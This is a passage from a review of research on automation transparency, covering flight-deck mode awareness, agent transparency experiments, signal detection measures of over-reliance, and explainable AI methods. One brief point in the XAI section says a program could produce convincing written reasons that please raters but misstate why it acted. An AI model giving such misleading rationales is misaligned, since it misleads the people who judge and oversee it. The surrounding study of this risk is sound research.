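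Nikolic and Sarter (2001) tested signals in pilots' peripheral vision. Some pilots had a more conspicuous version of the flight mode annunciator (FMA), and others had a strip of coloured light along the bottom of both monitors. Both groups noticed more changes than pilots with the ordinary FMA, but they still missed many. A follow-up study suggests this is partly because people are less likely to notice a signal appear at the edge of their vision when the background is moving and similar in colour to the signal, as it often is on a modern flight deck.

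Pilots rarely confused the two kinds of mode change. They misidentified one of 576 changes with the peripheral signals and seven of 168, or about 4 per cent, with vibrations. These totals include changes that pilots missed, so the error rates among those they noticed are slightly higher. Telling two signals apart is much easier than telling 25 modes apart. A vibration would mainly prompt the pilot to look at the label, which is little help if the pilot does not know what the label means.

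### What extra signals cost

A signal that works well in an experiment could become a nuisance on everyday flights. At the rate of mode changes in the Björklund study, a device that vibrated only when the automation changed modes would still go off about 14 times an hour, often for routine changes such as levelling off. Pilots might well learn to ignore it. Ohio State University also reports that pilots sometimes missed vibrations when they were using the arm with the device on it, and that the aircraft's own vibration might mask the signal.

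Stronger signals can also take attention away from other work. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five ways of drawing a controller's attention to an aircraft on a large screen. Movement worked better than colour, even animated colour. Controllers never missed notifications that used a pulsating box around the aircraft, concentric circles around it, or a change in the background's opacity. But the circles and the background change were intrusive and made people worse at their main task. The pulsating box did not have these problems.

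The timing of interruptions also matters. Sarter cites an experiment by McFarlane in which people responded promptly to interruptions that demanded immediate attention, but made more mistakes in the task they had been doing. People were more accurate on continuous tasks when they could choose when to respond, but they risked responding too late. A designer could reserve immediate interruptions for changes that need action within seconds, but the automation would have to estimate urgency well, which it may not be able to do when conditions are unusual.

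Highway-in-the-sky displays draw the planned route as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through. This precise guidance can keep a pilot's attention on following the path and away from traffic. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, an analysis of 35 simulator studies, found that using such a display had a large effect on how often pilots missed rare events, such as another aircraft entering the runway.

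Vakil's green line can also be wrong if the wind changes or the pilot enters a new command, because it assumes that the aircraft will continue much as it is. It becomes more reliable as a mode change gets closer. The gap between the green and magenta lines shows when the aircraft will depart from the plan, but it cannot show that the automation is about to malfunction. A prediction based on the MD-11's landing mode would presumably have shown a normal touchdown until the autopilot lowered the nose.

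Faulty data can be even harder to detect, because if the automation and the display use the same wrong sensor reading, the predicted path will agree with the automation's commands. The Royal Majesty's chart had this weakness, and a predicted course line would have looked just as convincing as the rest of it. The crew needed an independent source, such as a separate position reading, displayed where they could compare it with the chart.

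### Fourteen heuristics from 2025

In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) turned ideas like these into fourteen rules of thumb for designing and evaluating technology that works alongside people. The rules cover detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, shifting perspective and coordinating.

Under the heuristic on modes, a display should show the current mode, how the automation works in it, what the mode is for, and the conditions under which the automation will change to another mode. The 737-300's vertical-speed label shows only the current mode, and the pilot has to remember the rest. Under the same heuristic, the display should also clearly signal each mode change and always show the current mode.

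Several of the other heuristics resemble what Woods and colleagues had asked for. Displays should form patterns that people recognise quickly, show current data alongside past values and expectations, and let users predict the automation's behaviour. Another heuristic is to limit disruption by using the least assertive signal that will do. The options range from displaying information, through highlighting and interrupting, to taking control. This heuristic can conflict with the demand for clear notice of every mode change, so designers still have to decide which changes justify an interruption.

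The last heuristic, which addresses the problem with the Royal Majesty's chart, is that displays should reveal when the automation's model of the world is wrong, even if the automation has not detected the error. The suggested method is to show the automation's output alongside the data it used and other information about the world, so that people can spot a mismatch.

Jalaeian and colleagues based their heuristics on 120 articles, then tested them with two groups of practitioners. Eight people with one to 15 years of experience in design or human factors used an early version to evaluate five designs. After revisions, 13 others, with up to 25 years of experience, each evaluated two technologies they could try themselves. They rated how well each technology followed each heuristic, from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), explained their ratings, and commented on the heuristics'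 wording. The researchers then revised the heuristics again.

This process was a sensible way to find confusing instructions, but it did not test whether the heuristics lead to better displays. The published version includes changes made after the second trial, so neither group used the final version. Neither trial measured whether operators using a highly rated technology notice more mode changes or predict them better, and Jalaeian and colleagues call for empirical evaluation. Such a test would be worthwhile because a display can look good on inspection and still fail in use. For example, an evaluator might reasonably rate the FMA highly for its permanently visible labels and the box around each new one, even though pilots often miss mode changes.

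## Does showing more of the automation's reasoning help its operators?

Most displays described so far show what automation is doing or will do next. Few explain why, although "why" was one of the three questions Wiener heard most often in 757 cockpits. The reasons matter more when automation recommends a plan, such as which route to take or which vehicle to send, because the operator has to judge whether the plan is good.

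Researchers have studied this question mainly with agents, which are software or robots that pursue goals with some independence. In most experiments, people work with several versions of a display, each showing more about the agent than the last.

### The SAT model

The most widely used guide to what such a display should contain is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows, into levels that describe what the display has to provide.

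The table shows an example message at each level from an agent that plans convoy routes. The fog warning comes from an experiment described below, and the other two are invented.

| Level | Information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Recommend changing to the eastern route." |
| 2 | Reasoning, including the constraints the agent considered | "Dense fog ahead on the current route." |
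| 3 | Projected outcomes, with their uncertainty | "Arrival 10 minutes late, give or take 5." |

These levels correspond closely to Wiener's three questions. Chen and colleagues thought an operator would not always need every level. An operator in a hurry might manage with the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasons.

They expected each addition to increase workload because there would be more to read, although an agent that calculated outcomes could save the operator some effort. They did not expect trust to rise in general. A display that shows that an agent is unreliable should lower trust, so that people accept the agent's good suggestions and override its bad ones.

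### Choosing between an agent's plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent offered a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, which showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, or all three levels. In each set of eight, the agent's first choice was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. A participant who always accepted the first choice would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

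Performance and trust rose with each level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. The participants, who were college students, were best at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they saw all three levels (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*).

The fullest display added projections and uncertainty together, so the experiment cannot show which helped. Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up. Performance was best when the display included uncertainty, and workload was no higher, but people took significantly longer to respond. They may have needed the time to read the extra information. The researchers had also moved much of it from the map to a panel below, which could have slowed people down. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016)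 evaluated such an interface in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* and found that showing uncertainty improved performance but seemed to make the interface less usable.

### Keeping track of a robot

Selkowitz and colleagues applied the model to a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. Each person used four versions of the display. The first showed the robot's state and goal, the second added its main motive, such as saving time, and the third added the predicted effects on its resources and arrival time. The fourth also showed uncertainty. The researchers measured situation awareness with questions like those in SAGAT.

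According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, people understood the robot's reasons better with the third version than with the second. They also predicted what would happen to the robot better with the third version than with either of the first two. The choice of display accounted for about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in these scores (η² of 0.061 and 0.066). Trust was highest with the third version, workload did not differ between versions, and showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit.

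The improvement in understanding does not fit the model neatly, because it came when the display added projections to the reasons. Seeing the projected consequences may have helped people understand the robot's motive. If so, information assigned to one level can support awareness assigned to another.

In an experiment by Guznov and colleagues, people supervised a simple robot and put it back on course when it strayed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) gives examples of the robot's messages. At the lower level of transparency, the robot reported an obstacle and which way it was turning. At the higher level, it added that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision". The addition did not improve situation awareness or performance, and workload ratings rose, apparently because people had more to read.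 This was a weak test of whether projections help, because anyone who knows that a robot is turning away from an obstacle can guess the purpose.

### When a reason helps and when it doesn't

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied whether seeing an agent's reasons affects operators' complacency. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while also doing other tasks, and an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. The researchers varied only how much reasoning came with each recommendation. One group got no reasons, another got a reason such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third also got the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

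In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but not about the proposed one. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that participants given only the reason for the proposal chose routes better than the other two groups and showed less complacent behaviour. Their workload was no higher than that of participants given no reason. Also showing participants the age of the information removed the benefit.

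Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that the time was ambiguous. A busy participant could have read "1 hour" as the distance to the fog, or might not have known whether hour-old fog was still there. This is plausible, but the experiment did not include a clearer version such as "fog reported an hour ago", so the amount of information could also have been the problem.

The two groups that performed worse reported more trust in RoboLeader, so a researcher who judged the displays by trust would have preferred the wrong ones. The rise in trust in the Mercado experiment calls for the same caution, because the agent was equally unreliable with every display.

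In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasons now seemed to hurt participants whose questionnaire answers had indicated a tendency towards complacency more than they helped anyone. Operators who can already compare the routes may have little use for the agent's reasons, and those inclined to rely on the agent may accept its reasons instead of comparing the routes themselves.

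### Disagreement about the model

Skraaning and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it was too early to accept the SAT model as a basis for design. Their first objection was that researchers had built the levels differently across studies, and sometimes inconsistently within a single display. An improvement from level 1 to level 2 could therefore mean something different in each experiment. They noted that another review, by Bhaskara and colleagues, had independently found the same problem.

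The model's definitions partly explain this. The 2014 report lists the agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. In the squad robot experiment, even the level 1 display showed what most influenced the robot's reasoning, which sounds like level 2 information.

Their second objection is that the results only sometimes match the model's predictions. They found the most support for its predictions about task performance and trust. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and few studies had measured situation awareness. They describe the squad robot's effects on awareness as small, although by a common rule of thumb an η² of 0.06 is medium. They also wanted experiments to include a control condition with no transparency information, since most had compared one level of transparency with another.

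The model's developers had been more positive in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, where Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) wrote that performance "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent. That is hard to reconcile with the RoboLeader results. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), a summary of two studies, reports a more limited benefit for trust, which rose only up to a point and did not increase further when the display also showed uncertainty.

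By 2018, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues thought the original model might not be enough for complex military work. They expanded it to cover changing situations, the division of work between person and agent, and information passing in both directions. For example, an operator who sees that a plan depends on an unimportant constraint should be able to tell the agent to ignore it. This resembles the directability that Christoffersen and Woods asked for. The expanded model does not settle which information belongs at which level.

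The original report did not claim that operators always need every level, so a finding that one level fails to help does not contradict the model. This is probably the model's best defence, but it also makes the model harder to test, unless researchers say beforehand which levels should help with a given task.

### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested transparency without using the SAT levels. Licensed crews worked in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant. The first two experiments covered controllers, automatic programs, interlocks (which block an action until certain conditions are met) and other automation that acts on individual components. In the third, the automation acted much like an agent, carrying out operating procedures across the whole plant during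 a cold start-up.

The details in the table come from van de Merwe and colleagues.

| | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Plant-wide automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew's job | Operate the plant and respond to upsets | Monitor the automation and intervene after interruptions |
| Information added | Automatic activity shown next to components, detailed displays of controllers and programs, spoken messages | Separate displays of the current step, alerts, planned actions, and past and ongoing activity |
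| Performance | Faster responses, more deviations detected, more goals achieved | No clear benefit in responding to upsets, fewer deviations detected and fewer checks made |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in experiment 1, higher ratings in experiment 2 | No difference |

The first two experiments are strong evidence for transparency in this setting, because trained operators did better at realistic work and found it less demanding. Without the added information, a crew that sees a valve close has to work out whether a colleague, a controller or a protection system closed it. A label beside the valve shows what closed it, where the operator is already looking.

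In experiment 2, crews rated their own situation awareness higher when spoken messages said what equipment had failed and why than when the messages said only what had failed, or when there were no spoken messages. In experiment 1, where the feedback did not include the cause, ratings did not improve. These results favour giving reasons, but they rely on self-ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues mention another study in which transparency improved scores on an objective test of awareness but not on the same self-rating scale, perhaps because the scale measures confidence more than awareness.

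In experiment 3, some crews had extra displays that listed the automation's actions, while the others had to infer what it was doing from plant readings such as temperatures and pressures. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews had trouble monitoring both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This would explain why crews with more information detected fewer deviations.

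A list of the automation's actions also doesn't necessarily show whether they worked. If the automation opens a valve but the flow through it remains too low, the list can still show that the valve was opened and that the automation has moved on to the next step. A crew that follows the list may miss the problem. Crews without the list have to keep watching the plant readings, where the low flow appears.

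Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle to agents. Their results do not rule out a benefit for agents, because experiment 3 also differed from the others in the crew's job and in where most of the information appeared. The separate displays cannot fully explain the result, since the component experiments also included some. A useful next test would compare showing the plant-wide automation's activity beside the affected components with showing the same information on separate displays.

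### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Transparency can make people agree with an agent more often without making them better at judging its advice. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. If H is the share of correct advice that people accept, and F is the share of incorrect advice that they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling good advice from bad, and a more negative c means that they are more inclined to agree.

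Suppose an agent is right on 80 of 100 missions, and a new display raises the share of correct recommendations that people accept (H) from 88 to 92 per cent and the share of incorrect ones they accept (F) from 30 to 38 per cent. People then accept about three more correct recommendations and between one and two more incorrect ones, so they make more correct decisions overall. However, d′ stays at about 1.7, which means they are no better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. They accept recommendations more readily, as shown by the fall in c from −0.33 to −0.55. The change is harmful overall if accepting bad advice does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting good advice.

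*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in two experiments with students. On each mission, software called the Recommender advised the students which of two unmanned vehicles to send, and it was right 80 per cent of the time. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The high-transparency display also showed the Recommender's score for each vehicle and the conditions, such as rain, that it had taken into account.

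They then combined the results with those of four earlier experiments that used the same or a very similar task. The table compares high transparency with low. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Measure | 73 students | 88 students | All six experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correct advice | 92% against 88% (d = 0.43) | Higher (d = 0.46) | Higher |
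| Rejecting incorrect advice | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Telling good advice from bad (d′) | No significant difference | No significant difference overall | Higher |
| Inclination to agree (c) | Stronger (d = 0.54) | No significant difference | Stronger |
| Speed of correct decisions | No significant difference | Faster (d = 0.27) | Faster |

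Across the six experiments, high transparency also reduced workload and increased trust. People became better at telling good advice from bad, but only because they accepted more of the good advice. The combined result is more reliable than either new experiment alone, though all six come from overlapping teams using one kind of task. Practice may also matter. In the experiment with 88 students, those using high transparency in the last of three blocks were better at telling good advice from bad, as measured by d′, than those using low transparency (d = 0.60), but the first block showed no such difference.

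The way the Recommender failed may explain why the extra information did not help people reject bad advice. Sometimes it did not account for a relevant condition. The high-transparency display then left out the symbol for that condition, showed the wrong score and could put a green border around the wrong vehicle's bar. The rest of the graph made the wrong choice look well supported, so to catch the error, a participant had to notice that a symbol on the map was missing from the graph.

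In the Mercado experiment, people did get better at rejecting bad advice. The agent was wrong because it lacked outside information, and knowing what it had considered could help a participant see that it had left out the commander's intent. It was also wrong almost twice as often as the Recommender, and these more frequent errors may have kept people more alert. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

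In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found that transparency made people's use of the automation's advice more accurate in a similar vehicle task, but telling them how confident the automation was did not. Across this study, the squad robot study and the Stowers follow-up, the evidence on the value of showing uncertainty is mixed.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also let participants decide when to see the high-transparency information, expecting people to read it more carefully if they had asked for it. Participants chose it on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus. Their decisions were no more accurate when they had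 the choice than when the display was fixed. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never asked for the extra information.

### Differences between tasks

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments in safety-critical fields published from 2000 to early January 2021 and found 17 that met their criteria. They could not combine the effect sizes because many papers reported too few statistics, so they grouped the studies by what the participants had to do.

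- **Responding to proposals.** In three of the four studies that measured it, people became better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. No study in this group found higher workload. Response times fell in two studies, rose in one and stayed the same in another.
- **Supervising and intervening.** Results were moderately positive for situation awareness, workload and performance. The exceptions were the plant-wide nuclear automation and the robot that explained its turns.
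- **Monitoring only.** The results were unclear. Most of these studies did not measure performance, since the participants had nothing to do but watch.

Only two of the 17 studies found an increase in workload. One was the study of the turning robot, and in the other, people looked longer at the display each time they fixated on it. These results mostly contradict Chen and colleagues' expectation that more information would mean more work, at least for the displays tested so far. Most of these displays explained only one agent, and the participants in 12 studies were not experts in the work. A professional might use the information more efficiently, or might already know much of it.

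The evidence is strongest for showing reasons and projected outcomes that help an operator decide on a specific proposal, and for showing what simple automation is doing beside the equipment it controls. Showing more doesn't consistently slow operators down, and the effect on time seems to depend on the layout and the amount of reading. Over-reliance is harder to rule out. In one study of automated proposals, airline pilots acting as ground operators reviewed a planner's choice of alternative airports, and they checked its plans less when the display was more transparent. Checking less saves time when the plan is sound, but it could also let a bad plan through.

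## What did explainable AI take from this research?

A program that works from written rules can explain a conclusion by listing the rules it applied, as the early medical expert system MYCIN did. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), such lists helped people trust and understand the system, but they tended to contain far more than people wanted to know.

Systems that learn from data have no such list, and explainable AI (XAI) is largely a response to this problem. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) dates the abbreviation to 2004, but it became popular only after DARPA, the US military's research agency, took up the subject. DARPA planned a programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Its goal was to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems better (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI)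 program*, 2021). The emphasis on end users was fairly new. Skraaning and colleagues note that computer scientists had first developed these methods for the people who build AI.

Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an update on the programme, lists six questions a user might have, including why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it fails and how to correct an error. None covers what the system is doing now or what it will do next, which are two of the three questions Wiener heard most often from pilots. This is a little surprising, because DARPA's definition of XAI, quoted in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022), includes conveying how a system will behave in the future. In practice, the programme's work up to 2020 concentrated on explaining specific decisions after the model had made them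 (*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, 2020).

### Four explanations of one decision

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, who took part in the programme, use a formula for rent as a simple example of a model:

rent = 2.1 × area + 0.6 × bedrooms + 500

Suppose a company's program uses this formula to reject any flat with an estimated rent above $1,900 a month. The estimate for a two-bedroom flat of 700 square feet is about $1,971, so the program rejects it. The table gives four common kinds of explanation for this decision.

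| Kind of explanation | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | The area adds 1,470 dollars, the bedrooms add 1.20 and the base is 500 |
| Similar example | The program also rejected a two-bedroom flat of 710 square feet |
| Counterfactual | The program would have accepted the flat at 666 square feet |
| Written reason | "The estimated rent is over the limit because the flat is large" |

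Anyone can check these against the formula. Druce and colleagues then put two intermediate formulas between the inputs and the rent, which makes the pattern much harder to see. Multiplying out the steps shows that, in their second version, the rent falls as the flat gets larger, which few readers would notice. A neural network may have millions of intermediate quantities, and the non-linear steps between them prevent anyone from reducing it to one short formula.

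Feature weights for a neural network often come from an approximation. The well-known method LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input to identify which features mattered most there. The weights may be quite different for another input.

Counterfactuals are also difficult to put in useful terms. If a vision system fails to detect a pedestrian, engineers can change the pixels and run it again, but a useful explanation would refer to something like the brightness of the pedestrian's clothes. There may also be many changes that would have altered the outcome. Druce and colleagues borrow the example of flowers that died because neither the gardener nor the Queen of England watered them. Only the gardener's failure seems worth mentioning, but in 2021 Druce and colleagues still considered it an open research problem to get a program to make that choice.

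Written reasons are the easiest explanations to read, but a convincing one may have little to do with what produced the action. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a guide to evaluating explanations, describes a study in which people rated the reasons that players of the video game Frogger gave for their moves. The raters wanted reasons that were understandable, reliable and detailed enough, and preferred those with implications for later moves. A program could generate similar-sounding reasons that please raters but are wrong about why it acted.

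### Explanation as sensemaking

Gunning and Aha (2019) report in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that DARPA also funded a team to apply psychological theories of explanation to the programme's evaluations. This work brought in Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and Gary Klein, who had studied how experts think and use technology. Klein's theory of sensemaking resembles Mumaw and colleagues' account of pilots' monitoring. Klein calls a person's provisional idea of how something works a "frame".

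On this view, an explanation is one more piece of data that a person fits into a frame. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) therefore treat explanation as an interaction that depends on what the user already knows and is trying to do. They list ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation, including "What will it do next?", which they connect with trust based on the system's "observability and predictability". *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) similarly defines a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, but acknowledges that this leaves the problem of producing one ill-defined.

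The quickest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask users whether it satisfied them. Hoffman and colleagues developed a rating scale for this and tried it on eight volunteers, who rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. The bad ones were sparse and included irrelevant details and some incorrect statements. The good ones scored higher, but the difference was only marginally significant. The test was also easy, because a clear, detailed but wrong explanation would be harder to recognise as bad.

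The 2023 guide warns that people can feel satisfied with an explanation even when their understanding is patchy or mistaken, so it lists eleven ways to find out what they understand. In a prediction task, for example, users say what the system will do in a test case, how confident they are and why. This resembles the questions Sarter and Woods asked pilots in 1994, with a confidence rating added. Another method is to plant errors in an explanation and see whether people find them.

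Researchers were slow to adopt such tests. The 2019 review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* found few studies that directly examined users' mental models, and some of those relied on self-reports. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites a survey in which usefulness and satisfaction were the most common measures for several purposes, including user trust. It also mentions an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users rated their own understanding lower after a test of their mental models. At least one pilot in the 1994 study had the same experience.

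A correct mental model may not be enough either. Buçinca and colleagues, whom Shymanski also cites, argue that having one does not reliably predict how well a person and an AI system perform together, and that researchers should measure their joint performance. This is reasonable when the two share a task. But if they perform poorly, researchers still need to know whether users misunderstood the system or understood it but could do nothing.

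### From situation awareness to explanation

Sanneman and Shah borrow more directly from cockpit research. Like Chen and colleagues in the SAT model, they adapt Endsley's levels of situation awareness, but they start from what a particular user needs to know instead of what an agent must disclose. Their first level covers what the AI did or is doing, and the second covers why. The third covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar situation, and what would have to change to produce a different outcome.

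A designer decides what to include by listing a user's goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information needed for each decision. Sanneman and Shah illustrate this with a rover that searches another planet for water. The rover follows a learned exploration policy and uses image recognition to classify rocks. An engineer monitors its condition and a scientist monitors its research, so they need different information.

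To test whether users have this information, Sanneman and Shah propose questions like those in SAGAT, the method in which researchers freeze a simulation and ask people what they know. They would ask the engineer for the rover's battery level, the power it needs to reach the next site, and whether it has enough to get there and complete the work. These questions are sensible, but the engineer could answer all three from a good battery display, without any explanation of the learned policy, so they test observability more than explanation. A question about the policy might be why the rover drove past a promising rock.

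The third level also combines questions that matter at different times. Someone whose flat the program rejected may want to know what would have changed the decision, while a pilot nearing the start of a descent needs to know whether the aircraft is about to descend. Some later work has moved towards the hypothetical question. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) uses the SAT levels but labels the third "What if?". *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) applies Sanneman and Shah's levels to automated cars and relates the third to what a car will do if the scene changes in a certain way. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) stays closer to Endsley and defines the third level by whether users can predict future behaviour.

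### Looking back and looking ahead

Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, distinguishes transparency from explainability mainly by timing. Transparency, which in this sense is close to observability, means that a display shows what the system is doing and is about to do. An explanation mostly concerns something the system has already done, and improves the user's mental model for next time.

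The National Academies make the same distinction. Their committee thought that people making decisions under time pressure would rely mainly on the live display, and that explanations would help them later, unless they had time to read one before deciding. The committee also recorded the opposing view that people in combat would be too busy even for a live display and would have to learn about the system in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards.

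In a study by Druce and colleagues, users commanded soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II and could hand some of them over to an AI. The researchers considered the AI too complex to explain during play, so they built an interface for reviewing a finished game. It combined a replay with a timeline of the AI's actions, and users could select any action to see which conditions had led to it. This partly answers the question of how we got into that mode, which Sarter and Woods added to Wiener's list, but only after the game.

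However, operators can receive reasons in time to use them, as they did with RoboLeader's "Dense Fog ahead." What an operator can learn from a method depends on its content as well as its timing, as the table shows.

| Method | What is it doing? | Why? | What will it do next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Not shown | Which inputs counted most in one output | Users must infer it |
| Similar examples | Not shown | Partly, by comparison | A guess, if the next case is similar |
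| Counterfactual | Not shown | What would have changed one output | Only under the change described |
| Written reason | Only if it appears during the action | Yes, if it is the real reason | Only if it states an intention |
| Summary of behaviour | Not shown | Not shown | What it tends to do in important situations |
| Policy explanation | Not shown | Which conditions lead to an action | Yes, for situations the user asks about |
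| Plan on display | Yes, if it marks the current step | Not by itself | Yes, until the plan changes |
| Notice of changed behaviour | Shows that something has changed | Yes, if it includes the reason | Not necessarily |

The first four methods, the common ones in the rent example, mostly explain a single output. Sanneman and Shah also place much of the XAI literature at their second level, which concerns why a system behaves as it does, but they found several methods that help with prediction. Amir and Amir summarise an agent's behaviour by selecting important situations and showing what the agent does in each and immediately afterwards. Someone who studies the summary may learn how the agent tends to behave, much as a pilot uses a simulator to learn how an aircraft behaves.

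Hayes and Shah developed a method that answers questions about an agent's policy, which is its way of choosing an action in each situation. A user can ask in which situations the agent will take a certain action, or what it will do in a given situation. With such a method, a pilot using vertical-speed mode on the 737-300 could ask when the automation will switch to level change. The answer would be the rule that many of the less experienced pilots did not know. But a user has to think of the question, and a pilot who does not suspect a mode change has no reason to ask about one.

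Showing the plan avoids this difficulty. Sanneman and Shah classify an agent's current plan as third-level information because it shows the user the next steps, much as the route on a pilot's map does. An agent by Floyd and Aha also reports when it changes its behaviour and identifies the feedback from the user that prompted the change. Of the methods here, this is the closest to what pilots lacked when a mode change they had not commanded surprised them.

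### Evidence instead of recommendations

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that most AI systems with explanations recommend an answer and then justify it. Miller compares this to a friend called Bluster, who always says which decision is right and defends it, even when unsure. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster, though the names may have influenced their answers.

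The argument depends on how people reach a decision. A doctor thinks of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and looks for evidence that would distinguish between them. When a system recommends a diagnosis, the doctor also has to work out why the system chose it. The recommendation can also make the doctor fixate on one answer. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

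Miller therefore proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people test their own hypotheses. In his example, a program examines a skin lesion and highlights the three most likely of seven categories, without choosing between them. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The program shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for another diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

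Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. He recommends the approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions that are infrequent enough to leave time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise notes that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. The proposal also still has something in common with Bluster, because the program is already making a judgement when it reduces seven categories to three. If it leaves out the right one, the doctor may never ask about it. The evidence can also be wrong, as it was when the Recommender in the vehicle experiments failed to account for a relevant condition.

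*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea. People who received evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received recommendations, though they were slightly more likely to rely on it too little. The result is encouraging for the proposal, but the balance could change with a more accurate AI, because failing to use its good advice would then do more harm.

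An autopilot acts without waiting for pilots to weigh hypotheses, so the proposal does not apply to most of what they monitor. It could help them diagnose a surprise, such as a 737-300 that fails to descend because either the altitude on the panel or the cruise altitude in the FMS is wrong. If the panel already shows a lower altitude, the first explanation is less likely. An FMS cruise altitude of 31,000 feet when the aircraft is at 29,000 supports the second. A display could show these facts side by side. But when airspeed is falling, many crews would probably prefer a direct recommendation like Bluster's.

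### Do the cockpit lessons apply to learned systems?

There are serious reasons to think that findings about flight automation don't apply to learned models. Engineers wrote the rule for each flight mode, so even if pilots don't know it, someone can look it up, teach it and label it. A learned model may have no rule that a person could read. The National Academies accept that it may not be possible to explain deep-learning systems "on a deep, causal level".

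Druce and colleagues ran into this problem with an agent they had trained to play Amidar, an old video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed clever because it would approach an enemy and turn away at the last moment. The researchers wanted to explain such moves by describing what the agent would have done in a different situation, for instance that it would have kept going if the enemy had not been there. They could not get sensible explanations, and at first suspected their own method.

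They then removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player elsewhere. The agent's scores fell sharply each time. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule, so they called its actions "fundamentally unexplainable". They compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and cannot say what would happen in a different scene.

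Some learned systems are less brittle. The researchers trained agents on 10,000 variants of another game, CoinRun, and tested them on new variants. Agents trained with one algorithm succeeded in 90 per cent of these, and agents trained with the type of algorithm used for Amidar succeeded in 80 per cent. An agent that copes with new situations has presumably learned something more general, though people may not be able to put it into words.

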